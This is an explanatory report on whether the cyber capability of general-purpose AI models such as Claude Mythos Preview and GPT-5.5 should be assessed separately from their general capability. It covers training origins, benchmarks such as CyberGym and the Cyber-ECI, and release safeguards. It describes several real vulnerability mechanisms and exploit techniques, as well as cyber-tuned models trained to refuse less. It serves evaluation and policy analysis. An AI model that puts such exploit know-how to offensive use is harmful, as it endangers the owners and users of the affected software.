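# Whether the cyber capability of general-purpose AI models should be assessed separately from their general capability

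## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

General-purpose AI models learn many kinds of task at once, so the same model can draft a letter, work through a mathematics problem or write a program. In 2026 the most capable of these models also became some of the best tools for finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Developers, governments and security firms now have to decide whether to treat such a model as a general system whose security skill rises along with its other abilities, or as something closer to a security product, with its own tests and conditions of release.

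Claude Mythos Preview made the question pressing. On 7 April Anthropic (2026), the company that trained it, announced it as a "general-purpose, unreleased frontier model", where "frontier" means among the most capable at the time. On the same day, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model performs strongly across the board but is "strikingly capable" at computer security. Because of that skill, Anthropic kept it from the public and gave it to a limited group of companies and open-source developers to repair their own software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic thus called the model general-purpose but released it as a security tool, and some people who wrote about it took it for one.

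Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, ran Anthropic's Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. Its post of 18 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026), counts the model among the "security-focused LLMs" (large language models) that Cloudflare had been testing, contrasts it with earlier general-purpose models, and uses the phrase "cyber frontier model". These labels fairly describe how Cloudflare used the model, but they have little support as a description of the model itself. Cloudflare does not claim that Anthropic trained it specially for security, and likens its cyber skills to its "emergent" habit of refusing some requests, which suggests that nobody deliberately built them in. Other frontier models, run through the same set-up, found a fair number of the same bugs and fell short mainly at combining them into a working attack.

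Airbus Protect (2026) went further and described the Mythos class as "specifically engineered for advanced cybersecurity tasks". This contradicts Anthropic's statement that it did not explicitly train for these abilities. Outsiders cannot confirm either account because they cannot inspect the training. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, with safeguards that stop everyday users from hacking infrastructure with it. That release fits the label "general" better, because a purpose-built hacking tool would have little commercial value with hacking blocked.

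### The terms

A *general-purpose model* is an AI model trained for many kinds of task, not just one field. Mythos Preview, which also writes ordinary software, is an example. A *cyber-tuned model* is a general-purpose model that has been trained further for security work or adjusted to refuse fewer security requests. *General capability* is what a model's scores across many unrelated benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) have in common, usually summarised as one number. The research organisation Epoch AI computes such a number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and a model that does well at both mathematics and programming will score high on it.

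*Cyber capability* is the ability to carry out offensive or defensive computer security tasks. *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, a taxonomy by Irregular, a company that tests frontier models, separates this ability from knowledge. For example, a model that can recite how intruders move through a network has knowledge, but it needs capability to work out which machine to target next from captured traffic and configuration files.

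Two parts of cyber capability matter most here, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) warns against conflating them. *Vulnerability discovery* means finding a flaw in software that someone could abuse, for instance by searching a codebase for a line that lets an outsider corrupt the computer's memory. *Exploit development* means writing working code that abuses a known flaw, for instance by finding the exact input that corrupts the memory so that the machine runs the attacker's commands. An attacker who doesn't already know of a flaw needs both capabilities.

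A bug that Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing library, shows that finding a bug does not necessarily give an attacker a working exploit. FFmpeg divides each video frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice owns which block of the picture. The table uses the number 65,535 to mean "no owner". Carlini and colleagues explain that an attacker can build a frame with 65,536 slices, so that a real slice carries that number. The decoder then treats an absent neighbour as a real one and writes outside its own memory. Automated testing and human reviewers had missed the bug for sixteen years, but the researchers judged that it would be hard to turn into a functioning exploit.

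Until Anthropic's team reported it, the FFmpeg bug was a *zero-day*, a flaw that the software's maintainers don't know about and so haven't fixed. Zero-days are useful to testers because a model may solve an old, published flaw by recalling accounts of it from its training data, but it cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody had found.

For controlled tests, evaluators mostly use prepared targets. In a *capture-the-flag task* (CTF), the model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden string, say from a file that only a web server's administrator can open. A *cyber range* is a simulated network in which the model attempts a multi-step attack from start to finish. Ranges test whether a model can combine the skills that CTFs test separately. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a range called "The Last Ones", which imitates a corporate network. AISI's *Our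 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the attack as 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. AISI's ranges had no active defenders.

All of these tests run the model inside a *scaffold*. This is the set of tools, prompts and control code that lets a model act as an agent (take many steps on its own). Carlini and colleagues used a simple one, consisting of an isolated container with the target program and its source code, a coding tool, and a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asks the model to find a vulnerability. Cloudflare, which uses the word "harness", built a far more elaborate one that typically runs around fifty bug-hunting agents at once and has a separate agent try to disprove each finding.

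*Safeguards* are the trained refusals, classifiers, monitoring and access rules that limit what users can get from a model. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of training a model to refuse a request to steal credentials. A model may be able to do much more than its safeguards let users get from it, so *cyber capability* here means the model's ability with safeguards off, unless stated otherwise.

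### Dual use

Security skill is *dual use*: the same work can serve an attacker or a defender. One example is confirming that a reported flaw is real. Carlini and colleagues had a final copy of Mythos Preview check each bug report. In Cloudflare's description of such checking, the model writes code that should trigger the suspected bug, compiles it in a scratch environment and runs it. If the program misbehaves as predicted, the flaw is real. If not, the model reads the failure, adjusts its guess and tries again.

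A maintainer with a long queue of doubtful reports uses the result to decide whether a fix is worth the trouble, and Cloudflare found that reports with such a proof took much less time to sort. An intruder with the same report learns that the target is worth attacking and gets the beginnings of the attack code. The work is the same in both cases, but who owns the software and what the person asking intends are different, and a model often cannot determine either. OpenAI makes the same point with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone preparing a patch or a break-in.

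Some security skills favor attackers more heavily. Irregular's taxonomy includes making an operation impossible to trace to its author, for example, which has far fewer defensive uses. But vulnerability discovery helps attackers and defenders about equally, so any rule that keeps it from the public also keeps it from defenders. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more in the long run, as they did from fuzzers, programs that bombard software with random input until it crashes. They concede that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if developers release models carelessly. Their employer sells the model they are making this forecast about, and the fuzzer precedent is only suggestive, because a fuzzer produces crashes while Mythos Preview can also write the exploit.

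### Origin, measurement and decision

Arguments about whether Mythos Preview "is" a cyber model tend to run three questions together, and they call for different evidence.

*Origin* is where the skill comes from. It may be a byproduct of broad training in code and reasoning, or the developer may have trained for it. Training records would settle this, as would comparisons between models with known differences in training if the records are unavailable.

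*Measurement* is the statistical question of how well a model's general score predicts its cyber capability. An example is how far off someone would be if they guessed a model's performance on a cyber range from its ECI alone. Epoch AI has made this easier to study by fitting a separate index, the Cyber-ECI, from about fifteen cyber benchmarks.

*Decision* concerns whether cyber capability should have its own threshold and its own access rule. A threshold is the level of ability at which the developer must add safeguards or hold back a release. An access rule could, for example, give vetted users functions that are unavailable in the public version. The decision depends not only on facts about models but also on how much damage a misused model could do, how quickly defenders can patch, and what defenders lose while they wait for access.

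Knowing that a model's cyber skill is a byproduct doesn't settle whether to test for it separately, though people often argue as if it did. Carbon monoxide is a byproduct of a household gas boiler, formed when fuel burns with too little air. Two boilers with the same heat output can give off very different amounts, depending on the state of the burner and the flue. Even if heat output did predict carbon monoxide well, somebody would have had to measure the gas to discover that, and somebody would still have to work out what concentration harms people, which a heat rating doesn't show. Houses therefore have carbon monoxide alarms. Unlike carbon monoxide, cyber skill is something defenders want, so a rule for it has to settle who gets access as well as how much is too much.

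The reverse inference, from a separate skill to a separate rule, also fails. If a developer trained a model intensively on chess, its chess rating might bear no relation to its general score, but nobody would hold back a release over it. A skill needs a separate rule only if it poses a separate danger, however the skill arose.

### The main positions

One view is that cyber skill results from general progress. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* calls Mythos Preview's strength in security a direct result of its broader capability. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 are general-purpose models whose cyber abilities follow a long-standing trend. He heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported body to which Anthropic and OpenAI belong. His clearest figures come from a software engineering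 benchmark, on which Mythos scored only slightly above an earlier forecast. For cyber, he lists vulnerabilities discovered by AI since 2024, which suggest that ability is growing but don't measure how fast. Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI, by contrast, puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend.

Others suspect targeted training. In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge guesses that Anthropic trained the model directly on cyberattacks by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that succeeded. He argues that attacks suit this method because checking whether an attack worked is much easier than devising one. He calls the idea highly speculative and claims no inside information. Targeted training does happen, though. According to SecurityBrief Asia, OpenAI says it trained an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, to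 identify software vulnerabilities.

Both camps are arguing about where cyber capability comes from. Irregular would test cyber skills separately whichever camp is right. It grants that coding skill and cyber capability are probably highly correlated in AI systems, but still limits its taxonomy to skills specific to security. One reason is that the correlated skills have no natural boundary, so by the same logic an evaluator could end up testing English. Another is that cyber tasks already exercise general skills, as when a model has to write a program to sort through a mass of network logs. AISI's practice is similar. Its paper *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes software engineering as a skillset related to cyber but broader, and AISI runs its own cyber suite alongside other people's measurements of software skill. Meserole also belongs in this group, because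 he asks for harder cyber evaluations built around realistic threats, which is consistent with his insistence on the trend.

Finally, Fort disputes that the model is the right thing to look at. He argues in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the advantage in AI security lies in the whole system, meaning the scaffold and the human expertise that went into it. His company, AISLE, runs its own vulnerability-finding system, so he has a stake in the answer. He gave eight small, cheap models the code that contained one of Anthropic's showcase bugs, and all of them spotted the flaw. But he had already isolated the relevant function for them, and he says the experiment does not show that such models can find and exploit the bug unaided. Most of them also still reported a vulnerability after the code had been fixed.

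Fort's argument implies that any cyber score measures a model together with a particular scaffold, though he is writing about where the commercial value lies and does not propose a rule for testing. Other evaluators' experience supports this. Cloudflare got poor coverage of a repository when it used an ordinary coding agent, and AISI says that its own simple scaffold understates what models can do. A developer who relies on a cyber score to decide about a release is therefore also guessing how good a scaffold other people will build.

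## Where a general model's cyber skill comes from

Developers train a large model in stages, and it could gain skill at breaking software in any of them. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. During post-training, the developer trains it to follow instructions and finish tasks, increasingly by reinforcement learning. Anthropic and its doubters disagree mainly about post-training, especially about whether Mythos Preview was trained on security tasks at that stage.

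### What each stage could contribute

Pretraining gives a model knowledge of security because the public web contains source code, advisories about known flaws and accounts of old attacks. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *CyberGym* that the models they tested may have been trained on some of the codebases and vulnerability reports in their benchmark. But knowledge alone doesn't make a model good at security tasks. For the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, Meta's MSL Preparedness Team and AI Security Team (2026) gave four open models a multiple-choice test of hazardous cyber knowledge and then forty capture-the-flag tasks. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest knowledge score, 70.5%, but solved the fewest tasks (seven), while gpt-oss-120b had the lowest knowledge score and solved the most (eleven).

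Reinforcement learning on programming teaches a model to act on what it knows. The developer sets a task that can be checked automatically, such as fixing a reported bug in a repository so that certain tests pass, and rewards the attempts that succeed. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In longer tasks the model works in a terminal for many steps, so it also learns to run programs, read error messages and carry on after a failure.

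Training on security tasks uses the same method with a different check. The model is given a flawed program and rewarded if its attack works, say by crashing the program or retrieving a hidden string. This could teach techniques that ordinary programming rarely requires. It could also simply lead the model to apply skills it already has to a new kind of problem.

### What an exploit needs

Much of the work is plain debugging, as in a log that Wang and colleagues reproduce. GPT-4.1 had to trigger a known flaw in a program that reads MNG image files. It was told, in a short description, which function was faulty and that the flaw appears when one section of the file is shorter than five bytes. The model searched the source code for the function, worked out how that section is laid out and found a sample image among the project's test files. It tried to inspect the image with a hex viewer, which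 was missing, so it installed one. Then it built a malformed file and ran the program, which did not crash. It added one null byte and ran the program again, and the program crashed.

A programmer tracking down an ordinary bug does nearly all of this. Carlini and colleagues describe Mythos Preview following the same loop, including adding extra debugging output to test a guess. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* reports that OpenAI's engineers used the company's coding agent to find display bugs and trace the cause of a poorly performing cache, which is similar investigative work with no attacker involved.

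Persistence matters because most guesses are wrong. In December 2025 OpenAI described how Andrew MacPherson, a security engineer at Privy, used GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to study a known flaw in React, a popular library for building web pages. His first few prompts failed, so he began prompting the model repeatedly and in large numbers. This uncovered three more vulnerabilities, which the React team published that month. Much of the persistence was MacPherson's, but training models on long tasks teaches them to supply some of it themselves.

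Other parts of the work have no counterpart in ordinary programming. For example, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which ranges of bytes have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. Carlini and colleagues explain that one step in that code is dangerous only if a reported range starts both below a gap and above the highest byte reported so far, which no number can do. But the code compares numbers by subtracting them, and it never checked where a range starts. A start about two billion bytes away makes both subtractions overflow, so both conditions come out true and the machine crashes. Attackers routinely look for such impossible values, but ordinary programmers seldom consider them because computers following the protocol never send them.

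Turning a crash into control of the machine takes further techniques. To exploit a flaw in the file-sharing server of FreeBSD, a related operating system, Mythos Preview chained together twenty fragments of existing code and split the chain across several network packets. Weaker models struggle with this kind of task. Meta's teams gave the four open models twelve exploitation exercises, and no model solved more than two. The models lost track during long sequences of steps, guessed when they should have used a debugger, and could not go beyond widely documented techniques. Training on long software tasks should reduce the first two problems, but whether it would teach a model to invent an attack is less clear.

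### The case for a byproduct

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to have its cyber capabilities. They attribute these to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and say that the improvements that make the model better at patching flaws also make it better at exploiting them. The overlap in sub-skills makes this believable. MacPherson's case also supports it, because GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out before GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI calls the first model it trained directly to identify software vulnerabilities (Pulse 2.0, *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.3-Codex, A Faster 'Agentic' Coding Model Built For Long-Running Work*).

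The size of the jump within one generation of models is harder to explain if cyber skill is a byproduct of general improvement. Anthropic's researchers had earlier asked Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous top model, to turn flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In a rerun of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

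Better general training could cause a sudden jump in a model's cyber score, because an exploit works only if every step in it works. Suppose an attack has twenty steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will complete the attack about once in a hundred tries. If better general training raises the success rate for each step to 97%, it will complete the attack more than half the time. These numbers are invented, and real steps aren't independent, but a steady gain in reliability can still look like a sudden new ability when the test counts only finished exploits, so a spike in the score is weak evidence of special training.

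A second laboratory soon reached a similar level. On 30 April 2026 AISI published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the evaluation used 95 capture-the-flag tasks at four levels of difficulty. On the expert level, GPT-5.5 had an average success rate of 71.4%, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview is within the margin of error, and Epoch AI later explained that the Mythos Preview score came from an early version of the model.

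Press accounts draw different conclusions from this result. The Decoder reports that AISI regards these capabilities as a byproduct of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* makes the conditional claim that, if broader advances are driving the gains, cyber risk may rise even when nobody optimises a model for attack. The evidence supports only the conditional claim, because a test of what a model can do doesn't reveal which part of its training produced the skill. If the condition holds, more models of this strength should follow soon from any laboratory that keeps improving its general models, whether or not it wants the cyber skill.

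The best evidence for the byproduct account comes from a later pair of models. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as "not specifically trained for cyber tasks" and says any cyber skill it has likely comes from general gains. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic also did not specifically train the earlier Opus 4.8 for cyber tasks. Both models took Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, which gives a model about 830 entry points into 228 open-source projects and no hint about where the flaws are. According to *How good is Opus 5 for cybersecurity*, a post by the security vendor MindFort, Opus 4.8 scored above zero on 38.5% of the targets and Opus 5 on 79.4%. If Anthropic's description of the training is right, vulnerability discovery roughly doubled without specific cyber training.

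### The case for targeted training

In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, Millidge notes that Mythos Preview improved hugely on cyber tasks, substantially on SWE-bench (a benchmark in which a model repairs reported bugs in real repositories) and less in most other areas. He argues that larger pretraining runs improve all skills modestly, at exponentially rising cost. When one skill improves much more than the rest, the cause is usually data and practice environments built for that skill, as happened with mathematics and coding olympiads. He infers that Anthropic added many security environments to its usual post-training, perhaps for the first time.

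He also explains why this would have been easy. Open-source software offers an endless supply of targets, and Anthropic already had the isolated environments where its models practised programming. It also had cyber tests from its safety evaluations, which he thinks it could easily have converted into training tasks. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen successes, so it teaches nothing to a model that always fails. A model that already programs well will occasionally succeed at an attack, and training can build on that. On this account, general coding skill is necessary for the jump but didn't produce it.

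The mechanism is sound, but Millidge's evidence that Anthropic used it is weak. He relies mostly on the spike in scores, which the arithmetic of multi-step attacks can also produce. He doesn't address Anthropic's denial that it trained explicitly for these abilities, though his post appeared four days after it. He writes instead that Anthropic's framing suggests a research breakthrough or larger pretraining.

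Anthropic's denial does not completely rule out Millidge's hypothesis. "Explicitly" could mean that training included no security tasks. It could also mean that the standard mix of training tasks already included some hacking puzzles and Anthropic did not increase their share for this model. A laboratory that collects every programming problem with an automatic check will eventually collect capture-the-flag tasks, because they come with one. On the second reading, Anthropic's statement and a weaker version of Millidge's hypothesis are both true.

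OpenAI has been more open about training for security. It directly trained GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, for security and offered it for a very broad range of tasks, so such training is not confined to specialist products. The training of its cyber-tuned models goes further. In August The Hacker News (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying that it trained GPT-5.6-Cyber on tasks such as finding zero-days and developing chains of exploits, and also to refuse less. In November OpenAI's *GPT-6 Cyber* introduced a model "trained to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities". The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays OpenAI's claim that this model beats the general model GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse, so broad training evidently leaves room to improve cyber skill.

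However, the first attempt at direct training did not produce a leap as large as the one seen with Mythos. SecurityBrief Asia and Pulse 2.0 both report that OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could carry out cyberattacks by itself. Millidge could reply that OpenAI had trained the model to identify flaws, which falls far short of practising whole attacks, and that the first attempt may have been small.

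If Millidge is right, developers can limit a general model's attack skill by leaving certain environments out of training. He also thinks that environments are scarce and that model size and computing power matter less, so he expects open models to reach a level similar to Mythos Preview's within about a year of his post. If they do, that would show that security training is enough to get a smaller model to that level, but it would not show how Anthropic got there.

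### Why coding skill need not transfer

In 2025 Wang and colleagues found three models that were trained heavily on coding but were not good at security, which is evidence against the idea that cyber skill follows from coding skill. They used CyberGym, a test built from 1,507 past vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects. Google's continuous fuzzing service had caught all of them, and the maintainers had fixed them. In the main version of the test, the model gets a short description of the flaw and the code from before the fix, typically over a thousand files, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. The attempt counts if the input crashes the old version of the program but not the fixed version, which shows that the model has hit the right bug.

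Eight of the eleven models tested were general-purpose, and three were specialists that other researchers had fine-tuned to do well on SWE-bench. With the same scaffold and a limit of 100 steps per task, Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest score, 17.9%. None of the specialists scored above 2.0%, despite their strong SWE-bench results. GPT-5 later scored 22.0% on a subset of 300 tasks with a large allowance for reasoning, compared with 7.7% with a minimal one.

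Wang and colleagues attribute this to a difference between the tasks. A repair on SWE-bench is often a small change in one place. To trigger a flaw, the model has to trace a path from where the program reads its input, through the whole codebase, to the faulty line, and then design an input that passes every check along the way. A model can become good at local repairs without learning to trigger flaws.

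However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of repair training. All three specialists have 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than, for example, the general model DeepSeek-V3. A better test would compare each specialist with the model it started from, but the eleven models do not include those. A model's habits also affect its score. OpenAI's o4-mini, a general-purpose model, scored only about 2.4%, and the researchers found that it often stopped to ask the user for confirmation.

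Meta reports that its Code World Model, another 32-billion-parameter coding specialist, competes with larger models on software engineering but performs at or below the level of its peers on cyber tests. It completed 41% of the intermediate steps on a set of practice machines, against 54% for Llama 4 Maverick. But it solved ten of the forty capture-the-flag tasks, a respectable score for its size, since Qwen3-Coder, a coding model with 480 billion parameters, also solved ten. The CyberGym result therefore shows only that narrow repair training in a small model need not carry over to security.

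Later general models scored far higher. Epoch AI puts Opus 4.6 at 74% on CyberGym and regards Mythos Preview as close to the benchmark's ceiling. Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* cites Anthropic's launch data, which put Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, at 83.8%. Scaffolds and settings have changed since 2025, and Epoch AI suspects that unclear instructions lower the top scores, but neither factor comes close to explaining a rise from about 20% to 74%.

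Opus 4.6 could trigger three-quarters of the CyberGym flaws but almost never turned a Firefox flaw into a working exploit, so the training that taught it to trigger flaws had not yet taught it to exploit them. This fits the split between sub-skills, since CyberGym mostly tests reading code, running it and trying again, while a full exploit also requires attack techniques and a long run of steps without a mistake. If targeted security training contributed to either ability, it more likely contributed to exploit development.

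### Two laboratories and the missing experiment

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview are both strong at hacking, and their test scores are nearly tied. The shared cause could be general, since both companies scaled up their models and trained them on long programming tasks, but similar security training at both companies would have produced the same near-tie. OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.3-Codex directly on vulnerabilities and would have had little reason to discard that material before training GPT-5.5. The test scores can't show whether it used the material again.

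Timing doesn't show which explanation is right either. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both went well beyond that trend, and AISI says it is unclear whether a new, faster one has begun. The two companies could have exceeded the trend at about the same time because both had started training larger models or because both had started training on attacks.

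An ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient and keeps everything else the same, would decide the matter. A laboratory would put two copies of one pretrained model through the same post-training, except that one copy would practise on security tasks and the other would spend the same computing time on ordinary programming. The stray hacking puzzles in the standard mix would have to count as security tasks, or the experiment would not address the ambiguity in "explicitly". The laboratory would then turn refusals off and test both copies on vulnerability discovery and exploit development separately. If the copies scored equally, the byproduct account would be right, but if only the copy with security practice could write exploits, Millidge would be right. Repeating the experiment on a smaller pretrained model would test his further claim that size is not the constraint.

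None of the comparisons described so far is an experiment of this kind, though Anthropic's results for Opus 5 and Mythos 5 come closest. Quartz reports that on the OSS-Fuzz test, Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time and Mythos 5 80%, but Opus 5 turned its findings into working exploits on only 4 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic presents the difference as deliberate, because it avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks. A company can only withhold training it knows how to give, which suggests that Anthropic had some such training available by July, but this doesn't establish that Mythos Preview received any in the spring.

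The difference between the 4 and the 13 could come from security training, general ability or chance. Zvi's *Claude Opus 5* quotes Anthropic as calling Opus 5 comparable to Mythos 5 on many evaluations and ahead on some, which suggests security training as the cause. But Anthropic also described Mythos 5 at its launch as the most capable model it had ever trained, so greater general ability could account for some or all of the gap. The counts are also small, and two equally able models would produce a split this uneven about one time in twenty. Results for a copy of Mythos 5 that had gone through the same training as Opus 5 would show how much of the gap comes from general ability.

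## How well a general capability score predicts cyber performance

A model's general capability score may predict its cyber skill, wherever that skill comes from. If it did so accurately enough, an evaluator could estimate a new model's cyber ability from its general score, and a separate cyber test would add little. Checking this requires a general score and a cyber score on the same scale, which Epoch AI's ECI and Cyber-ECI provide.

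### How the index works

The method behind the ECI, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different papers. A student with 60% on a hard paper may be better than one with 80% on an easy paper. The method estimates the difficulty of the papers and the ability of the students together, which it can do as long as enough students sat more than one paper. For AI models, Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula

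expected score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

The slope, α, sets how quickly the expected score changes around that midpoint. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability score of 140 is expected to get 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 is expected to get 59% and 72%. A benchmark with a steep slope separates models well only when their capability is near its difficulty.

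Epoch AI estimates every C, D and α at once, using only benchmark scores and not a model's date, size or developer. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the best general score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) appeared.

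Almost none of the benchmarks behind the general ECI test security, so a model's general ECI can at best predict its cyber results. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains how the cyber version works. Epoch AI first adds 34 cyber benchmarks to the general pool and fits all the benchmarks together, which puts their difficulties and slopes on a common scale. It then holds the difficulties and slopes fixed and estimates each model's capability again from its cyber scores alone. Finally, it rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 score 130 and 150, as they do on the general ECI. A model with a Cyber-ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 performs on cyber benchmarks as one would expect of a model with a general ECI of 160.

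The figure of 34 is consistent with the "about fifteen" cyber benchmarks in Epoch AI's June article on Mythos if the larger figure includes each part of a suite separately. Fifteen of those parts are cyber ranges that OpenAI runs internally. They make up nearly half the list, so an OpenAI model's cyber score may depend heavily on OpenAI's own tests. Most of the fifteen suites measure exploit development, and the Cyber-ECI is much less informative about vulnerability discovery.

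### A worked example

On a hypothetical cyber benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a general ECI of 160 should score σ(0.1 × 10) = σ(1), or about 73%. If it scores 88% instead, its implied cyber level is the capability at which 88% would be the expected score. Inverting the formula gives 150 + ln(0.88/0.12)/0.1, or about 170. This is ten points above the model's general score, which is about eight months of progress at a rounded rate of 15 points a year.

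One such result wouldn't prove much, because benchmark scores are noisy. Before looking at any data, Epoch AI assumes that the noise at a benchmark's midpoint is typically ten percentage points. With that much noise, a model that should score 73% will score 88% or more a few times in a hundred by luck, and an evaluator who compares dozens of models will see a few such scores. The Cyber-ECI reduces the problem by combining several benchmarks.

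Capability is also harder to infer from scores near a benchmark's ceiling. On the invented benchmark, moving from 73% to 80% takes about four points of capability, but moving from 88% to 95% takes more than nine. A few badly written tasks at the top of a benchmark can therefore shift a model's implied capability by months of progress.

The slope also matters when interpreting a raw improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in a suite called FrontierCyber, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This would amount to a gain of about 6 points if the suite were as steep as ARC-AGI, or about 16 if it were as shallow as WeirdML. The counts alone therefore don't show whether a model's cyber skill has improved more than its general capability.

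### Evidence for one common factor

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlations, which are 1 when two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so a model's rank in mathematics predicts its rank in coding nearly as well as a second coding test would. The benchmarks were general ones, in the categories of mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so the result applies to cybersecurity only by analogy.

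Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the same pattern using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then the next best sum that is uncorrelated with the first. The first component captured about half the variance, with fairly even positive weights across the benchmarks, so it amounts to a general capability score. Earlier studies had similar results. In one that Krakauer cites, by Ilić and Gignac (2024), a single factor accounted for about 66% of the variance across 591 models.

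The second component was much weaker and only borderline significant. Models score high on it if they are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, which explains the paper's title. Security tests are mostly agentic, so if a Claude model does better on them than its general score predicts, part of the difference could come from a general strength in agentic work rather than from skill at security. Comparing its cyber score with its scores on non-security agentic tasks would help to separate the two.

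Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common factor. Under the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability governs performance on all sorts of tasks, so anything that raises it raises every score. Under the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look about the same either way. But if the contingent explanation is right, a general score predicts cyber skill only while developers keep investing in both, and the prediction will fail for any developer that puts unusual effort into security or deliberately holds back on it. Epoch AI regards the second component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

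### Why correlations across years mislead

A general capability score correlates more strongly with cyber performance when the sample includes models from many different years, because a 2026 model beats a 2023 model at nearly everything. Similarly, shoe size predicts reading ability among children aged five to fifteen, but hardly at all among ten-year-olds. Epoch AI acknowledges that a wide range of release dates raises its correlations. It gives the example of METR's time horizons, a measure of how long a task a model can complete, where the models range from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025.

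The correlation between general and cyber scores depends heavily on how much the models in the pool differ in general capability. Suppose a model's cyber score equals its general score plus a random deviation with a standard deviation of 5 points. In a pool of models whose general scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the two scores would correlate at 0.95. Among models released in the same season, whose general scores might have a standard deviation of 2 points, they would correlate at only 0.37. The typical error in predicting cyber scores from general scores is 5 points in both pools, but in the first it is small compared with the differences between models. Epoch AI's published general scores cover a very wide pool, from 54 for a small open model of April 2023 to 162 for Claude Fable 5.

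There is some evidence that the common factor is weaker among recent models. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) applied principal component analysis to four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and code, separately for each period. The first component captured 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 on. Krakauer says four models are too few to confirm the change statistically.

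Model size can have the same effect as date. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, fitted factor models to results from a public leaderboard and concluded that the dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for model scale. If so, a model's parameter count might predict its scores about as well as the supposed general ability does.

A high correlation across several years is therefore of little use to someone deciding about a new release, because the models that matter are all recent and near the top of the general scale. The decision depends on how much two of these models can differ in cyber skill when they have the same general score and came out at about the same time.

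### Ahead of the cyber trend

Since early 2025, the Cyber-ECI of the leading models has risen along a roughly straight line. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of this line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released sixteen days after Mythos Preview was announced, was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

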